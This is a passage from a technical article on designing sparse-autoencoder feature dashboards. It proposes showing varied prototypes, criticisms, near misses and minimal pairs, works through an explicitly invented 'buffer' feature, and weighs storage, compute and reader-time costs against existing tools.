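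Outsiders can't trace a feature to its training examples in most widely used models, because the developers don't publish the training data. Chen and colleagues used the Pythia and OLMo models, whose data is public. Neuronpedia's dashboards for Google's Gemma models take their examples from other collections, which can show what activates a feature but not where it came from. Garima and colleagues point out that TracIn can also score a text that was never in the training data, if the model's checkpoints are available. The score estimates how the text would have affected the model. This may help someone plan further training, but it doesn't identify the feature's source.

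## What a dashboard built on these principles would show

Tracing where a feature came from takes too much work and is too uncertain for a routine dashboard, so the design below uses only texts on which a builder can measure the feature's activation. It has 20 places, to match a list of 20 top examples. How the places are divided is only an illustration, since nobody has tested which division helps readers most.

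| Kind | Places | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6 | the main kinds of text that activate the feature |
| Lower-strength examples | 4 | how far down the scale each kind continues |
| Criticisms | 2 | activating texts that fit none of those kinds |
| Near misses | 4 | similar texts that don't activate the feature |
| Minimal pairs | 4 | the effect of changing one word |

A minimal pair needs two texts, but one can be a prototype the dashboard already shows, so each pair adds only one text.

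### Filling the places

The builder runs a corpus through the model and the SAE, then divides the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into five equal bands. Up to 100 random snippets from each band form a pool. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. *Groups.* Compare the snippets by how much earlier features contributed to the activation, and merge similar ones until the remaining groups are too far apart. The method must be able to return a single group. Snippets in groups with less than 5% of the pool count as leftovers.
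2. *Prototypes.* Use facility location to choose one snippet from the more active half of each group. Any spare places go to the largest groups.
3. *Lower-strength examples.* For each of the four largest groups, find the lowest band in which it makes up at least 5% of the snippets, and pick one of its snippets there at random.
4. *Criticisms.* Among the leftovers, take the snippet with the highest witness value, add it to the page and repeat. The search has to exclude the main groups. The page gives rare groups more than their share, so the witness function would otherwise ask for more of the commonest one.
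5. *Near misses.* Search the inactive passages for those most similar to the prototypes, and for those that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction. Prefer passages that fit the current label.
6. *Minimal pairs.* Have a language model write ten one-word edits of each prototype, and measure the activation on all of them. Show some edits that remove the activation and at least one that barely changes it.

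One useful edit is to replace the active word with a synonym. EleutherAI, an AI research institute, suggested this in 2024 to test whether a description is precise enough.

### The buffer feature

Paulo and colleagues' broader description of the buffer feature also covers cushions, "buff" and "Buffy". All the snippets, activations and percentages below are invented to fit that description.

| Kind | Text | Activation |
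|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The army patrols the buffer zone. | 9.1 |
| Prototype | Rinse the cells twice in phosphate buffer. | 8.8 |
| Prototype | The program reads the file into a buffer. | 8.5 |
| Prototype | Savings gave her a cushion. | 5.2 |
| Prototype | My uncle is a real history buff. | 4.6 |
| Prototype | We watched Buffy last night. | 4.4 |
| Lower strength | Leave a ten-minute buffer between meetings. | 1.7 |
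| Lower strength | The grant gives us some cushion. | 1.2 |
| Lower strength | Film buffs will enjoy the extras. | 1.4 |
| Lower strength | Buffy is on again at nine. | 2.6 |
| Criticism | The new patch buffs the healer. | 2.9 |
| Criticism | Buff the table with a soft cloth. | 2.4 |
| Near miss | A low wall separates the two gardens. | 0 |
| Near miss | Insurance protects the firm in a bad year. | 0 |
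| Near miss | Lunch is a buffet on the terrace. | 0 |
| Near miss | The vampire slayer returns to Sunnydale. | 0 |
| Minimal pair | The army patrols the *border* zone. | 0 (was 9.1) |
| Minimal pair | *Grandma* gave her a cushion. | 0 (was 5.2) |
| Minimal pair | My uncle is a real history *fan*. | 0 (was 4.6) |
| Minimal pair | We *fed* Buffy last night. | 4.2 (was 4.4) |

The page can also print each group's share of every band. This takes up no places, because the builder has already sorted the pool.

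| Activation | Buffer | Cushion | Enthusiast | Buffy | Leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6–8 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4–6 | 50% | 20% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 2–4 | 34% | 16% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 0–2 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 0% | 40% |

The top 20 examples of this feature would all be about buffers. They might cover armies, chemistry and computing, so the list could look varied and still leave out three of the four groups. The new page shows that the feature has at least four kinds of trigger, although a reader might reasonably count "buffer" and "cushion" as one meaning. There may be other kinds that are too rare to appear in the pool.

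The band table shows the activation levels at which each group appears. "Buffer" appears in every band, while "Buffy" doesn't appear below 2. None of the 100 snippets in the lowest band mentions Buffy, so the group's true share there is probably under 3%. Leftovers make up 40% of the same band, so any label will work badly for very weak activations.

The inactive texts change the label most. From the top examples, a reader would expect the feature to respond to a wall between two gardens or to insurance, but it responds to neither. It doesn't respond to "buffet" either, so the letters "buff" aren't enough to activate it. It responds to a sentence about feeding somebody called Buffy but not to one about the vampire slayer that doesn't name her, so it seems to depend on the name and not the television series. A better label would be "the words *buffer*, *buff* and *Buffy*, and *cushion* when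 it means a reserve". Only one pair of texts supports the part about *cushion*, and replacing "Savings" with "Grandma" changes more than the meaning of that word. A careful reader would try "The loan gave her a cushion" before accepting that part of the label.

### What the broader selection costs

Both kinds of page require somebody to run the model on a corpus, and one run serves every feature. For very large models, even this is hard, and a list of top examples has the same problem. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains that the software for running models with a trillion parameters merges requests into constantly changing batches, so engineers can't simply record the model's activity.

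The first extra requirement is storage. A program that keeps only each feature's top 20 snippets can discard everything else as it goes. *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for EleutherAI's Delphi library, recommends saving activations over at least 10 million tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features, about 50 are active on each token, so 10 million tokens produce 500 million values per layer. At 12 bytes each, these take up 6 gigabytes, compared with about 30 megabytes for every feature's top 20. If a short trial run first estimates each feature's maximum, the program can save only the pool of 500 snippets per feature, which takes up less than 0.8 gigabytes, not counting the text.

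Rare features need a larger corpus. In Paulo and colleagues' 10-million-token sample, 30% of the features in an SAE of this size fired at most 200 times, and half of those never fired. Zhuo and colleagues used 1.5 billion tokens, and each of their roughly one million features fired at least once. Their SAE has 100 active features per token, so saving every active feature's value would take 1.8 terabytes per layer. Neuronpedia holds over five terabytes of data and has more than 50 million searchable features and other directions, which works out to roughly 100 kilobytes for each.

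Edited inputs take little compute for one feature but a lot for all 131,000. Ten edits of each prototype come to 60 short texts, or about 1,200 tokens, per feature. Each feature needs its own edits, so the total is 157 million tokens, about 16 times the 10-million-token corpus.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar trade-off. Its agent inserts nearly every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. For one feature, this took an average of 0.59 million token positions, compared with 4.72 million for the corpus behind Neuronpedia's page. For 100 features, it took 86% more token positions than the corpus, because five features needed extra scans that the system didn't share with the others.

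The scans found tokens that the corpus examples had missed. For one feature, the 45 examples on Neuronpedia were mostly of the word "the". None contained any of the 22 tokens that the scan found, such as the Italian "Nella" and "Nei", which suggested that the feature responds to words for "in the" in several languages. A dashboard could show one of these tokens as a criticism. But another feature stayed inactive on every token until the agent put "Despite" in front, so very short test texts can miss a feature that depends on context. Liu and colleagues also got better descriptions when they started from Neuronpedia's examples instead of the scans, both before refinement (82.1% against 72.7%) and after (91.4% against 88.5%).

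An agent uses a lot of language-model tokens. One agent used about 758,000 per feature, though this included working out how the feature affects the model's output. EleutherAI's basic method uses about 1,000 to write a description. Dashboard builders would probably reserve agents for features that somebody is already investigating.

Embeddings cost little to compute. Paulo and colleagues estimate $50 to embed 100 snippets for each of 100,000 features, so embedding 500 per feature would cost about $250. A larger embedding model didn't significantly improve their scores, although they consider the question under-investigated. Choosing how to measure similarity is harder, because different measures can produce different groups. The measure in step 1 also requires SAEs for earlier layers, so a builder without them might have to use embeddings instead. As a precaution, a builder can repeat the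 grouping with a second measure and mark the snippets that change groups.

The reader's time is the hardest requirement to estimate. Someone can skim 20 near-identical snippets in seconds, but has to read 20 varied ones. Criticisms slowed people by about a third in Kim and colleagues' small pilot. If the new page takes one minute longer to read, reviewing 1,000 features takes about 17 extra hours. Testing whether that time is well spent would also cost money. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues describe existing crowdsourced tests of feature descriptions as noisy, costly and typically limited to the highest-activating inputs.

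### Parts that already exist

A dashboard could show people the same active snippets and near misses that Delphi can give to the model that writes its feature descriptions. When the user turns on the option, Delphi converts active and inactive snippets into embeddings and uses FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, to find the inactive snippets most like the active ones. Its ContrastiveExplainer then puts both kinds in the model's prompt, so that the description is less likely to mention something the inactive snippets also have. The sample settings in *Automated Interpretability* allow up to 15 active and 5 inactive snippets, or 20 in total.

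*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also searches for similar inactive sentences, but uses them to test descriptions that are too broad. Having a language model write near misses may be less reliable. EleutherAI found in 2024 that models weren't good at writing text that almost contains a concept, though newer models may well be better.

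EleutherAI has also tested whether features depend on context. For features that respond to only a few different tokens, it placed an active token among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still fired. If "Buffy" activated the buffer feature in most of these random sequences, the reader would know that the name alone is enough to activate it.

Neuronpedia saves the activations from text searches so it doesn't have to rerun the model when someone reloads or shares the results. If it saved readers' live tests too, and displayed the sentences that failed to activate a feature, each page would gradually collect near misses. Someone could also build the new layout separately, since Neuronpedia provides machine-readable data for each feature page and its open-source project includes export tools.

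Two research displays contain other parts of the design. The SAEfarer tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* puts a box for the reader's own text directly under the examples, where someone who has just formed a theory is likely to notice it. Ma and colleagues' reports on supposed reasoning features list strong examples and an interpretation, followed by activating texts that involve no reasoning, such as a description of a textbook page with integers and fractions inside a yellow rectangle. These texts act as criticisms of the label "reasoning". A builder would still have to add grouping by meaning and a way to choose criticisms automatically.

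### Keeping the top examples

Top examples have advantages besides being easy to compute. The same rule selects them for every feature, so when two pages draw on the same corpus, they differ because the features differ and not because a clustering program grouped the examples differently. Nobody has to choose a similarity measure or a number of groups, which also leaves less room for picking snippets that support a favoured label. Sometimes the strongest examples are also the clearest, as they were for the food feature.

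These advantages don't require all 20 places. On the buffer page, the three strongest examples could replace the three buffer prototypes without hiding any of the groups. They need a label such as "strongest", so that readers don't mistake them for a random sample. With the same layout for the food feature, readers would think of "food" straight away and could check whether the lower-strength examples also fit that idea.

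A second layout keeps the 20 mixed snippets on the main page and puts the full list of top examples in a separate tab. The tab takes little extra storage and lets readers compare the feature with those on older dashboards. Someone scanning hundreds of features needs a shorter view, perhaps a table with one strong example and one near miss in each row, and can open the full page for any feature that matters.
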